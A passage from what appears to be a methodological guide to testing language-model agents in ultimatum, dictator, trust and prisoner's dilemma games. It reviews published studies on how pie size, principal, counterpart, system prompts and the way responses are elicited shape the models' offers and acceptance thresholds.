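Such averages can hide opposite reactions in different pairings. When Gemma played for itself against another AI, its estimated offer fell from 50% of $10 to 5% of $10,000. When it advised a person who faced an AI, its recommendation rose from almost nothing to about 86%. An evaluator should use at least two pie sizes in every pairing and report the results separately. To compare roles, the evaluator should also use the same pie size in both, because otherwise the amount of money could explain a mismatch.

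### Whether an even split is possible

An agent that offers half the pie may dislike inequality, or it may simply pick the obvious number. An earlier study had interpreted ChatGPT-3.5's tendency to give half as fairness. In *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) repeated the experiment to examine whether inequality aversion, altruism or the pull of an obvious number could explain this tendency.

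One remedy is a pie like the £7 that Costa-Gomes and colleagues used, where the whole-pound offers closest to half are 43% and 57%. A pie of 101 points wouldn't work, because 50 is practically half. A small pie makes offers less precise, though, because each step is 14% of the total.

Another remedy changes what a gift is worth. In one dictator game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, the dictator starts with $100 and the other player receives $4 for every dollar given up. Different motives now lead to different answers:

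| What the agent does | Gives up | Keeps | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its own money | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Equalises the two payoffs | $20 | $80 | $80 |
| Repeats the familiar "half" | $50 | $50 | $200 |
| Maximises the total | $100 | $0 | $400 |

An agent that equalises payoffs and one that repeats "half" both give $50 in the ordinary dictator game, but their answers are $30 apart in this one. An agent that maximises the total has no reason to prefer one split over another in the ordinary game, because every split adds up to $100.

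The way a prompt presents the options can also suggest an answer. A sample prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists possible gifts from $0 to $100 in steps of $5. It also includes an example in which the dictator keeps $60 and gives $40, and the proposer's instructions use the same figures. People offer 40% on average in the ultimatum game, so a model that copied the example would look human. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving no example, or by giving two, one in which the proposer keeps most of the money and one in which the counterpart gets most of it.

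### For whom the agent plays and whom it faces

Araujo and Uhlig's four pairings vary both the principal and the counterpart. The table shows the offer in each pairing, estimated from their regression for a pie of about $316, the midpoint of their range of pie sizes on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Average over all tasks | For itself, facing an AI | For itself, facing a person | Advising a person who faces an AI | Advising a person who faces a person |
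|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 7% | 18% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 28% | 20% | 43% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 94% | 73% | 3% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 52% | 67% | 62% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 50% | 83% | 61% | 63% |

Llama 3.3 70B offered 44% on average, close to the human average, but none of its four pairings came near that figure. It gave nearly everything to another AI when it played for itself, and recommended giving almost nothing when it advised a person playing against an AI. The overall average alone would make the model look like a typical human proposer.

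#### The principal

A model playing for itself gives up nothing real, so its offer is weak evidence of how it would treat someone else's money. Three of the six models recommended smaller offers when advising a person than they made when playing for themselves, whether that person faced an AI or another person, and only Llama 3.3 70B changed by more than 50 points. Gemma recommended offering an AI more than it did when playing for itself, but offering a person less.

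Changing the principal also changed the request. In one version a person asks the model how much "I" should propose, and in the other the question is how much "you" propose. A request for advice may lead a model to draw on textbook recommendations, which could explain some of Llama's change.

Neither version covers an agent that makes the decision itself on a principal's behalf, as a company's purchasing agent would. An evaluator could turn Niszczota and Antoniou's delegation scenario into a prompt, but should make clear who ends up with the money. In their text, the model "will receive" the $10, although whatever it keeps goes to the person who delegated the decision.

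#### The counterpart

When they played for themselves, four of the six models offered more to a person than to an AI. GPT-5 mini, for example, offered 18% to a person and 7% to an AI. Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B offered less to a person than to an AI. The higher offers to people may be good strategy, because people refuse low offers and a payoff-maximising AI wouldn't. They may also reflect a preference for people over machines, and only a dictator game with both kinds of counterpart could distinguish these explanations.

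The comparison between human and AI counterparts is less controlled when the model gives advice. In that case, the prompt calls an AI counterpart "an artificial intelligence model" but a human one only "someone else", which could mean a stranger, a friend or a business rival.

An AI counterpart may also be playing for a person. In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and their co-authors (2024) had people play against humans and algorithms. The subjects generally treated the two alike, but were more willing to forgo money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. The study shows that "another AI" is an incomplete description of a counterpart, though it didn't test language models as players. Araujo and Uhlig don't specify in their prompts whether the other model plays for anyone.

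#### Newer models

Published results for models released in 2026 are scarce. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated Araujo and Uhlig's design with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, and collected 6,832 offers. All five products made average offers between 30% and 47%, and offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was human. None was as extreme as GPT-5 mini or Llama 3.2 3B, but the effect of the pie's size still differed between products.

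Gu attributes the narrower range to successive rounds of training on human feedback, which he thinks lead models to behave as if they were human. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the later products differ from Araujo and Uhlig's six models in size and developer as well as in training. Three of the six have at least 27 billion parameters but run on a laptop, and two are far smaller.

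### Whether generous offers come from fear of refusal

Neither selfishness nor fairness easily explains an offer above half the pie, and Araujo and Uhlig have changed their explanation. The third main finding in their earlier abstract was that models forgo a large share of the money they could have earned. In their January 2026 paper, they linked this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the highly rated ones. They suggested that this training may make a model too polite to bargain. In their revised abstract for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the third finding is that the generous offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". On this reading, the models give money away to make sure of a deal.

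High forgone earnings don't show whether a proposer is generous or greedy, because an offer can reduce earnings by being too high or too low. Araujo and Uhlig assume that human responders refuse any offer below 25%, so a proposer with $100 can earn at most $75. One who offers $60 keeps $40 and forgoes 47% of that maximum, while one who offers $10 is refused and forgoes all of it.

The evidence for the new reading is the reasons models wrote with their offers. Many models treated refusal as the main danger and recommended a larger offer to reduce it. They often presented fairness as a way to get an offer accepted, and when the responder's preferences were unknown, they recommended giving more to be safe.

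These explanations don't always make economic sense. Mistral 7B advised a person facing an AI to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9, in order to make a deal more likely. Even if the AI was certain to accept $9, the person would earn more on average by offering $5, as long as the AI had more than a 20% chance of accepting it (0.2 × $5 = $1). Fear of refusal can justify offering half, but offering $9 only makes sense if the person has a very strange belief about the responder or an aim other than earning money. Mistral's advice may have maximised the chance of a deal without accounting for what the deal was worth.

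Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason doesn't show what produced the offer. Many models moved away from equal splits when the pie or the counterpart changed but still used the language of fairness. Some described the ultimatum game as zero-sum, although both players get nothing if the offer is refused, or recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game with only one round. The answer format also puts the rationale before the amounts, so writing the rationale may affect the offer.

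If the generosity comes from fear of refusal, it should disappear when the counterpart can't refuse. Araujo and Uhlig didn't include a dictator game, so their results can't test this prediction. Results from other models are mixed. In the study by Polachek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing as dictator and a little as proposer, which supports the prediction. The two published samples of its reasoning mention that people often refuse offers below 20%, compare this with the advice in the instructions, and end with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20, so its stated reason matches its behaviour. GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 were much more generous as dictators than as proposers, which contradicts the prediction.

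An older result also seems to support it. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, collected 50 responses per game from each of five leading models of that year. Most chose an even split as dictator and as proposer. Gemini 1.5 Pro often split evenly as dictator, but as proposer it offered $90 to $99 out of $100 in many runs. Xie and colleagues interpret these high offers as altruism, but they look more like a way to avoid rejection, since they appeared only when the other player could refuse.

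Gemini may also have simply confused the two shares, since a selfish proposer would *keep* $90 to $99. Polachek and colleagues found that a version of the same model offered almost nothing, which fits this explanation, though their instructions also encouraged low offers. Asking for both amounts and discarding answers that don't add up, as Araujo and Uhlig did, catches some errors but not a swap of the two shares. A simple check is to have the model state what each player would receive if the responder accepted.

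### What the system prompt contains

Many commercial assistants run with a long system prompt that their provider wrote, while most experiments use a short one or none. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested how much this matters in the dictator game. They compared eight system prompts: one empty, three very short, and four that were versions of those used for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

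The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times, which gave up to 100 observations for each combination of model and system prompt. Each model answered freely and then converted its own answer into two amounts. This lets a model explain itself naturally, but any mistake it makes in the conversion becomes part of the data.

Most of the models usually gave half the money, well above the 28% that human dictators give. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little, except for Mixtral. DeepSeek's longer prompt made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, and Grok's had a similar effect on those two. The Claude prompt made no significant difference. Einwiller and colleagues inconsistently list Llama both among the models that these prompts made more generous and among those that hardly changed.

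DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split in almost every condition. Gemini's split changed sharply between neutral versions of the same instructions, and it gave away far more when the currency was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". A test with only one wording might have made Gemini look either fair or extremely generous. The study covers only the dictator game, so it doesn't show whether the same system prompts would change offers or refusals in the ultimatum game.

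A system prompt that assigns a personality has a much larger effect. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Schwieren and colleagues (2025) gave 17 open-source models five personality profiles, from least to most selfish. The share of fair offers fell from 91% with the least selfish profile to 17% with the most selfish, a decline 34% steeper than among human proposers. Such a result is mainly useful for predicting what a badly written instruction might do.

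Models also don't follow such instructions completely. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, to be greedy, fair or selfless. They expected a greedy proposer to start by keeping at least 70% of $10 and a selfless one to keep at most 30%. The models almost always chose a strategy whose label matched their instructions, such as "propose greedily", but the greedy and selfless agents proposed less extreme splits than expected. Yadav and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on human preferences makes the models avoid extremes. The game allowed up to five rounds, with a new offer after each refusal until the last round. A low first offer is less risky under those rules, so the amounts aren't comparable with offers in the standard one-round game.

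Repeating one sentence in the prompt can change how much a model offers. Polachek and colleagues begin all their prompts by asking the model to respond as if it were human. In a second version of the ultimatum prompt, they repeated this request at the end. The average offer rose by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for the model listed as Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4. It didn't change for GPT-5.1, and it fell by 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 runs with the repeated request, whatever the size of the pie.

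If an agent is already in use, the test is most informative with the system prompt it normally runs with, including any instructions from its principal. A second test with an empty or minimal system prompt shows how much those instructions affect its offers. In either test, the agent needs the same prompt as proposer and responder, apart from the description of its role. If it makes offers as a "helpful assistant" but states its minimum acceptable offer as a "tough negotiator", a difference between the two amounts is not evidence that the agent is inconsistent.

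## Setting the responder's task

An acceptance function gives the probability that a responder accepts each possible offer. For a payoff maximiser, it is 100% at every positive offer. For a person who refuses anything below 30 points out of 100, it jumps from 0% to 100% at 30. Araujo and Uhlig find that some language models accept minimal amounts as responder, while others reject low offers as people do.

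An evaluator can ask an agent for its minimum acceptable offer, show it offers from a fixed schedule in separate runs, or let it respond to live offers from a proposer. Each method depends on a different assumption about the agent or its counterparts.

### Asking for a minimum

The quickest method is to ask the responder for the minimum amount it would accept. A typical prompt, from *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), explains the rules for dividing $100 and then asks for this minimum. The answer is in the same units as a proposer's offer, so the role-reversal test can compare the two numbers directly.

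Asking the responder for the smallest offer it would accept assumes that it would refuse everything below that amount and accept everything else. A single number can't show that an agent would accept 20 points, refuse 30 and accept 40. An agent that accepts and refuses at random will also name a minimum if the prompt requires one.

Prompts that ask the responder for a minimum acceptable offer differ in whether that amount is binding. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tells the models that they will reject any offer below the amount they name. The amount is then a binding decision, but the rule applies it automatically, so the agent never refuses an actual offer. Without such a rule, the amount is only the agent's prediction of what it would do.

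Those predictions may be wrong. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues' (2025) finding that models often endorse one position and then act against it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that stated preferences don't always predict later behaviour. Neither point is specific to ultimatum games, but a direct check is easy. If an agent names 30 as its minimum, the evaluator can offer it 20, 25, 35 and 40 in new runs and see whether it refuses the first two and accepts the others.

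The same caution applies to attempts to change an agent's fairness. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues strengthened patterns of internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had linked to generous giving in the dictator game. The model then made higher offers in the ultimatum game and stated higher minimums for the offers it would accept. This suggests a link between the two roles, but a higher stated minimum doesn't establish that the model would refuse more offers.

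A stated minimum can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. The responder prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* repeats the $60-$40 example from the proposer's instructions. A model that copied the example in both roles would offer $40 and demand $40, and would pass even the strictest version of the role-reversal test. Another version of the prompt lists 21 possible minimums, which may influence the answer in a different way.

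### Showing a fixed schedule of offers

With a fixed schedule, the evaluator chooses the offers and the agent accepts or rejects each one. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, uses such a schedule, with all six whole-dollar splits of $5. This is the strategy method without an imposed cut-off, so a respondent can accept $2 and refuse $3.

A language model that sees the whole list of offers can make its answers look orderly, for example by putting the cut-off between rejecting and accepting in the middle. Showing each offer in a separate run prevents this. The responder prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) presents one offer for splitting 100 tokens. It also states what both players receive if the responder accepts or rejects, which reduces the risk that the model confuses the two shares.

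The method assumes that an agent treats an offer invented by the evaluator as it would treat one from a real counterpart. It also needs many runs per offer. If an agent's true acceptance rate is 50%, twenty runs give an estimate with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Twenty acceptances out of twenty are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14%, so small differences in acceptance rate between neighbouring offers are weak evidence that the agent treats them differently.

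Repeated sampling may be unnecessary where a model's probabilities are available. In an early simulation of responders, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) measured the probability that a model would continue a text with "accept" or "reject". Each text described a named person deciding whether to accept an offered share of $10. The study used every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and 10,000 pairs of names.

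The largest of the five GPT models in this experiment accepted offers at rates close to those of humans. Its simulated responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The smaller models accepted good and bad offers at about the same rate. The players' names also affected acceptance. With the largest model, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time on average, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man only 20% of the time. These are simulations of particular people, so they don't show how the model would respond when it plays for itself.

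The models may also match the human data because they are recalling published results. Aher and colleagues acknowledge that the models were almost certainly trained on descriptions of the classic experiments. For this reason, the researchers wrote new material for their other three experiments, but they kept the standard $10 game for the responders.

### Letting the agent answer live offers

Live offers come closest to actual use because the agent responds to amounts that proposers choose. But the evaluator can then observe the acceptance function only at those amounts. If all the proposers offer between 45 and 50 points, the evaluator doesn't learn how the agent would respond to an offer of 20.

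Corazzini and colleagues had Gemma-7B play both roles with pies of 2 to 10. They defined its threshold as the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time, found a value close to 1, and concluded that it accepts almost any positive offer. But when they gave the players male and female names, offers averaged 46% to 48% of the pie. If offers were similar in the version without names, an offer of 1 out of 10 must have been rare. With a pie of 2, an offer of 1 is an even split, so accepting it doesn't show whether the model would accept a low offer.

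Their estimate of alpha, the dislike of being behind in the Fehr-Schmidt function, doesn't fit the conclusion either. An alpha of 0.454 implies an acceptance threshold of 24% of the pie, so the model should refuse offers of 1 or 2 out of 10. A player who accepts 1 out of 10 can't have an alpha above 0.125. A fixed schedule of offers with a larger pie would have located the threshold more precisely.

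People can behave differently depending on whether offers are live or hypothetical. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found role-reversal consistency of 93.0% with direct response (live offers) and 72.7% with the strategy method (hypothetical offers). But *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) reports no significant difference between the methods when people chose in sequence whether to cooperate (p = 0.236). Some explanations for the human gap, such as feedback from an earlier role, don't apply to an agent that starts every run with an empty context. An evaluator can therefore measure the acceptance function with a fixed schedule of offers and use live offers to see which parts of it matter in practice.

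### Separating a remembered threshold from a calculated one

When a model refuses 20 points out of 100 in the standard game, the refusal may reflect an aversion to unequal splits, or it may reproduce training text about human responders. Bin Tareaf's SILICA, an open set of tests released in August 2026, uses altered payoffs to separate memory from calculation. The largest of the twelve models tested has 32 billion parameters.

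In the responder experiment, each model received offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100, with twenty games for each offer. A responder that rejected an offer got nothing in one version and a guaranteed 40 points in the other. In the second version, a payoff maximiser should reject any offer below 40 and would earn the same by accepting or rejecting an offer of exactly 40.

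People's thresholds average about a third of the pie, so a model that had only learned the human pattern would start accepting at around 30 points. In the version with the guaranteed 40, this model and one that calculated its payoff would both reject 20 and accept 45. They would differ only on offers between about 30 and 40, which the first model would accept and the second would reject. The most useful offers in this schedule are therefore 33 and 37.

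Bin Tareaf's original design used self-play, in which copies of one model take both roles, and seven of nine models never produced an offer in that range. This is likely given the models' standard offers, since nine of the twelve models offered 40% or more on average and the other three offered between 20% and 22%. A responder that only receives offers of 50 or 20 gives the same answers whether it remembers or calculates. The fixed schedule solved this problem by giving all the models the same offers.

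The table shows how the models' thresholds changed when the responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer. The threshold here is the highest offer a model refused, so a payoff maximiser would have a threshold of 37.

| Threshold when rejection paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| At 37, where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill 7B |
| Higher than in the standard game | Qwen3-14B (from 25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (from 33 to 40) |
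| Lower than in the standard game | Qwen2.5-14B (from 33 to 10), Mistral 7B (from 50 to 45) |
| Unchanged | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2 9B |
| Present only in this version, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Absent in this version | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

R1-Distill rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. According to Bin Tareaf, it was the only one of the twelve models with the threshold the payoffs required. It was also the only one trained to reason step by step before answering. The Qwen3 models have an optional reasoning mode, but Bin Tareaf switched it off. One small reasoning model is too little evidence for a general claim about reasoning, and Bin Tareaf cautions that the results don't show how frontier models behave.

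Qwen3-8B accepted the offer in all 540 games in both versions, even when rejecting an offer of 10 points would have given it 40. (Nine offers with twenty games each make 180. Bin Tareaf doesn't explain the larger total, but running the schedule three times would produce it.) Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 rejected offers too rarely and unsystematically to have a threshold. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 rejected nearly every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earns more points.

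#### Two results that allow another reading

Bin Tareaf classifies Qwen2.5-7B as having moved only part of the way. But Qwen2.5-7B's threshold of 40 means that the highest offer it refused equaled what it got for refusing, so it lost nothing by refusing that offer. Judged by the threshold alone, it fits the payoffs as well as R1-Distill does.

Qwen3-32B is Bin Tareaf's clearest case of a remembered threshold. It had no threshold in the standard game, but when it got 40 points for rejecting an offer, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Inequality aversion could produce the same choices if the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. For example, a responder who doesn't mind being behind (α = 0) but slightly dislikes being ahead (β = 0.2) would value the guaranteed 40 at only 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32, because the proposer is left with nothing. This responder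 would refuse 30 and accept 33, and would accept every offer in the standard game.

Changing the guaranteed amount would distinguish between the two explanations. If the responder got 20 points for rejecting, a remembered threshold would stay near 30, a payoff maximiser would refuse offers below 20, and the responder with a beta of 0.2 would refuse offers below 16. Testing several amounts would also guard against mistaking a fair-minded agent for one that can't calculate.

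### Why an average rejection rate is not enough

The next table shows three invented responders in the game where rejection pays 40 points. All of them face SILICA's nine offers equally often.

| Responder | Rejects 10, 20, 25 | Rejects 30, 33, 37 | Rejects 40, 45, 50 | Average rejection rate | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the payoffs | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 41.7 points |
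| Rejects two in three at random | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 37.4 points |
| Rejects only the better offers | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 32.8 points |

The averages are identical, although only the first responder has a sensible threshold. The same problem affects real models. Qwen3-8B accepts every offer, but its average rejection rate makes it look as if it were following a remembered script. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refuse almost every offer, and their averages make them look as if they were following the payoffs.

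Scoring each decision against the payoffs is of limited help, because a model can do fairly well without taking the amounts offered into account. Bin Tareaf calculates the share of games in which a model makes the more profitable choice. When rejection paid 40 points, R1-Distill scored 98%, compared with a median of 61% for the twelve models. But a model that rejected all nine offers would make the more profitable choice on six of them and score 67%, which is above the median.

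An average can still be useful for comparing conditions that use the same offers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presents every offer below half the pie for several pie sizes and asks for a one-word answer. It tests whether models reject more unfair offers after a prompt has induced sadness or disgust, as some experiments with people have found, and most of the models did. Because the offers were the same for each emotion, a higher average shows more refusals, but not where on the scale they occurred. The average also gives more weight to large pies, since there are 49 whole-dollar offers below half of $100 but only four below half of $10.

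Reporting the acceptance rate at each offer avoids these problems. If an agent's acceptance rate rises steadily as the offer increases, the offer it accepts half the time is a reasonable summary. If it doesn't, any single threshold would be misleading, and a role-reversal test should use the agent's acceptance rate at the amount it offers when proposing.

### What a rejection does

The guaranteed 40 points changed what the responder gains by rejecting. An evaluator can also change what the proposer loses from a rejection. In the standard game, both players lose their share if the responder rejects, so the responder can punish a stingy proposer by rejecting. In the impunity game, which Bolton and Zwick studied in 1995, the proposer keeps its share even if the responder rejects.

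The table compares a payoff maximiser with an inequality-averse responder whose alpha is 0.8 and beta is 0.25. The pie is 100 points, offers are in whole points, and the guaranteed 40 goes only to the responder.

| Version | Responder gets after rejecting | Proposer gets after rejecting | Payoff maximiser rejects | Inequality-averse responder rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 0 | 0 | no positive offer | offers below 31 |
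| Guaranteed payment | 40 | 0 | offers below 40 | offers below 43 |
| Impunity game | 0 | the share it proposed | no positive offer | no positive offer |

In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who rejects an 80-20 split therefore loses 20 points and widens the gap from 60 points to 80. Neither self-interest, inequality aversion nor a wish to punish the proposer can explain that choice, though a person might still refuse out of pride or as a protest. An agent that refuses 20 points in the standard game but accepts them in the impunity game is sensitive to how its refusal affects the proposer. An agent that refuses in both games may simply associate low offers with refusal.

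Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, had crowdworkers and a GPT-3 model write everyday scenarios to replace abstract games. It was extremely difficult to invent a convincing reason why the proposer should lose its share when the responder declined, so they used the impunity rule, which lets the proposer keep it. They describe the test as measuring whether the responder acts on "some sense of injured reputation".

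Among the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger ones recommended rejecting stingy offers more often than smaller ones. The rejection rate changed little with size in GPT-3 models without this training and in UnifiedQA, another family of language models. Chan and colleagues see the trend as consistent with the fairness people show in experimental games. But people's refusals in the standard game are a poor comparison, because they cost the proposer money. In the scenarios, a model that recommends rejection makes its principal poorer without costing the stingy proposer anything.

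Such a refusal might lead to a better offer next time if the two people expected to deal with each other again. Yet Chan and colleagues found no significant difference in the models' advice between scenarios that described a single encounter and those that described a repeated one.

The scenarios were also unreliable. Crowdworkers approved only 29% of the 400 that the GPT-3 model wrote for the dictator and ultimatum games. They often rejected a scenario because the proposer had no right to divide the item. The researchers checked a sample and estimated that the rate of wrongly approved scenarios was 28%. Some of the models' answers may therefore be about situations that weren't the intended game.

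Realistic scenarios are still worth using because the standard rule is rare outside the laboratory. A seller who turns down a price keeps the goods, and the buyer keeps the money and can go elsewhere. An evaluator who tests a purchasing agent should give both players the outside options they would have in practice and state them in the prompt. The prompt should state the same options when the agent plays the proposer, because a proposer that loses nothing from a refusal has no reason to raise its offer.

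## Testing cooperation when one player moves first

The ultimatum game tests how an agent divides a fixed sum. In many deals the players can also make the sum larger, but only if one takes a risk first. For example, a buyer's agent that pays before delivery relies on the seller's agent to ship the goods, and both firms gain only if it does. An agent that offers even splits may still refuse to pay first as a buyer, or take the payment and ship nothing as a seller, so cooperation has to be tested separately.

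### What sending and returning measure

Suppose the sender in a trust game passes $6 of its $10. The transfer triples to $18, so the receiver, who also started with $10, now has $28 and the sender has $4. *Playing both roles in the trust game* (Burks, Carpenter and Verhoogen, 2003) describes two rules of fairness that a receiver might follow. The simpler one is to return half of the $18. The other is to return two thirds, which leaves both players with $16.

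| Receiver returns | Sender finishes with | Receiver finishes with |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 | $28 |
| One third ($6) | $10 | $22 |
| Half ($9) | $13 | $19 |
| Two thirds ($12) | $16 | $16 |

The sender makes a profit only if the receiver returns more than a third.

How much a player sends depends on how much it expects back (trust), how much risk it will take, and how generous it is. According to *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), people sometimes send money even when the receiver can't return any. An evaluator can measure this generosity with a version of the game in which the receiver can't return money, which *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) includes in its simulations with Gemini 2.0 Flash. If an agent sends $6 in the ordinary game and $2 in this version, the prospect of a return accounts for about $4. The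 evaluator can also ask the agent how much it expects back. Replacing the receiver with a lottery that has the same odds shows how much risk the agent takes when no other player is involved.

The prompt's description of the counterpart can affect how much money a model predicts it will get back. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained to be prosocial with models trained to be antisocial. When the counterpart had no record of past exchanges, the prosocial models predicted a larger return and sent more to an unfamiliar person. After ten exchanges in which the counterpart had reciprocated, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to someone described as the user of an AI assistant, while the prosocial models sent about $8.60 to both. A trust-game prompt should therefore state who the counterpart is and whether it has a record.

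In a single round, the receiver gains nothing by returning money. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses the word "trustworthiness" for how far a model repays trust. But a receiver may return money for reasons other than reciprocity, the wish to answer kindness with kindness. In the example, each dollar returned narrows the gap between the players by two dollars, so a receiver with a Fehr-Schmidt beta above one half would return $12 simply because it dislikes being ahead. A dictator game that starts with the same $28 and $4 would show how much the agent gives when it hasn't been trusted. If it returns $12 in the trust game but gives only $5 in the dictator game, the other $7 is a response to being trusted.

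### Roles in games that look symmetric

The prisoner's dilemma has two roles if one player chooses first and the other sees that choice. With the standard payoffs, a second mover who sees cooperation can defect for 5 points or cooperate for 3. By cooperating, the second mover gives up 2 points so that the first mover gets 3 instead of 0. This decision resembles returning money in the trust game.

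The first mover's decision resembles sending money. Cooperating earns 3 points if the second mover also cooperates and nothing if not, while defecting earns 1 point if the second mover also defects. A first mover that cares only about its own average earnings should therefore cooperate if it believes the second mover is more than one-third likely to cooperate in return.

An evaluator should record what the second mover does when the first mover defects as well as when it cooperates. An agent that cooperates in both cases is generous or indifferent to the first mover's choice, but it isn't reciprocating.

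A public goods game can separate the roles of contributor and punisher by adding a second stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce each other's earnings. Under Bin Tareaf's rules, each point spent on punishment takes 3 points from the target. In his four-player game, a lone free rider, who contributes nothing, earns 44 points, compared with 32 under full cooperation. If the other three players each spend 2 points on punishment, the free rider ends up with 26, less than it would have earned by contributing.

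Punishing also reduces the punishers' own payoff from 24 points to 22. In a single round they gain nothing in return, so a payoff maximiser would never punish. An agent might contribute generously and never punish, or contribute little and punish others for doing the same, so contributing and punishing need separate scores.

### When people know they will play both roles

Burks and colleagues tested how playing both roles changes people's behaviour in the trust game. They divided 130 students at Middlebury College into three groups. Students in the first group each played one role. The second group played both, but found out only after sending money that they would also be the receiver. The third also played both, and knew this from the start. Those who played both roles had a different counterpart in each.

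| | One role | Both roles, told after sending | Both roles, told in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 | 46 | 40 |
| Average sent, out of $10 | $6.50 | $6.52 | $4.73 |
| Average share of the tripled amount returned | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| Average return for each dollar sent | $1.31 | $0.75 | $0.51 |

People who didn't yet know about the second role sent almost exactly as much as those who played only one role. Those told in advance sent significantly less than the other two groups combined (p = 0.01). Returns differed significantly between every pair of groups. On average, trusting a stranger made money when people played one role but lost money when they played both.

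Burks and colleagues had expected the opposite, that playing both roles would remind people of the Golden Rule and raise both amounts. Their alternative explanation is that people feel less responsible for a counterpart who has a second chance to earn money.

Arithmetic supports this explanation. If everyone sends $6 in the two-role game, each person keeps $4 and receives $18, so everyone has $22 before returning anything. A receiver who only wants to reduce inequality therefore has no reason to return money. In the one-role game, the same transfer leaves the receiver with $28 and the sender with $4.

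People told in advance that they would play both roles returned less than people told after sending. Reduced responsibility doesn't explain this difference, since both groups knew about both roles by the time they returned money. A referee suggested that playing both roles may instead make the experiment feel like a competition, in which keeping the money seems fair.

The effect may not carry over to other games. Burks and colleagues cite Snijders and Keren (1994), who found more trust and trustworthiness when people played both roles of a similar game. In two ultimatum game experiments, proposers who played both roles demanded more, but a survey of earlier experiments found that they demanded less.

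The same students took a personality test that measures cynicism and willingness to manipulate others. Those with higher scores sent less money but didn't return a smaller share. This suggests that sending and returning depend on partly different traits, although Burks and colleagues note that another study, which used a modified game, found the reverse.

### What to tell an agent about the other role

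A prompt for the trust game has to explain what both players can do, but it doesn't have to mention that the agent will play both roles. The human results show that mentioning this could change the outcome, so the default test should tell the agent only its current role and start each run with an empty context.

If the evaluator does announce both roles, the announcement should appear in both the sender's and the receiver's prompts, so that the agent has the same information for each decision. The students who learned of the second role only after their first decision sent as much as people with one role but returned much less. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the students were trusting but untrustworthy, although part of the gap came from what they knew when they made each decision.

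The announcement should also say whether the agent will face the same counterpart in both roles, because the two players could then repay each other for how they were treated. Evaluators can reasonably give this information to an agent that will both buy and sell after deployment. They shouldn't assume that the announcement affects a language model the way it affects people, but they can measure its effect by running the same game with and without it.

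### Language models as senders and receivers

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested the public chatbot versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024, so its results are for models that are now old. The human comparison data came from an earlier experiment with 82 women.

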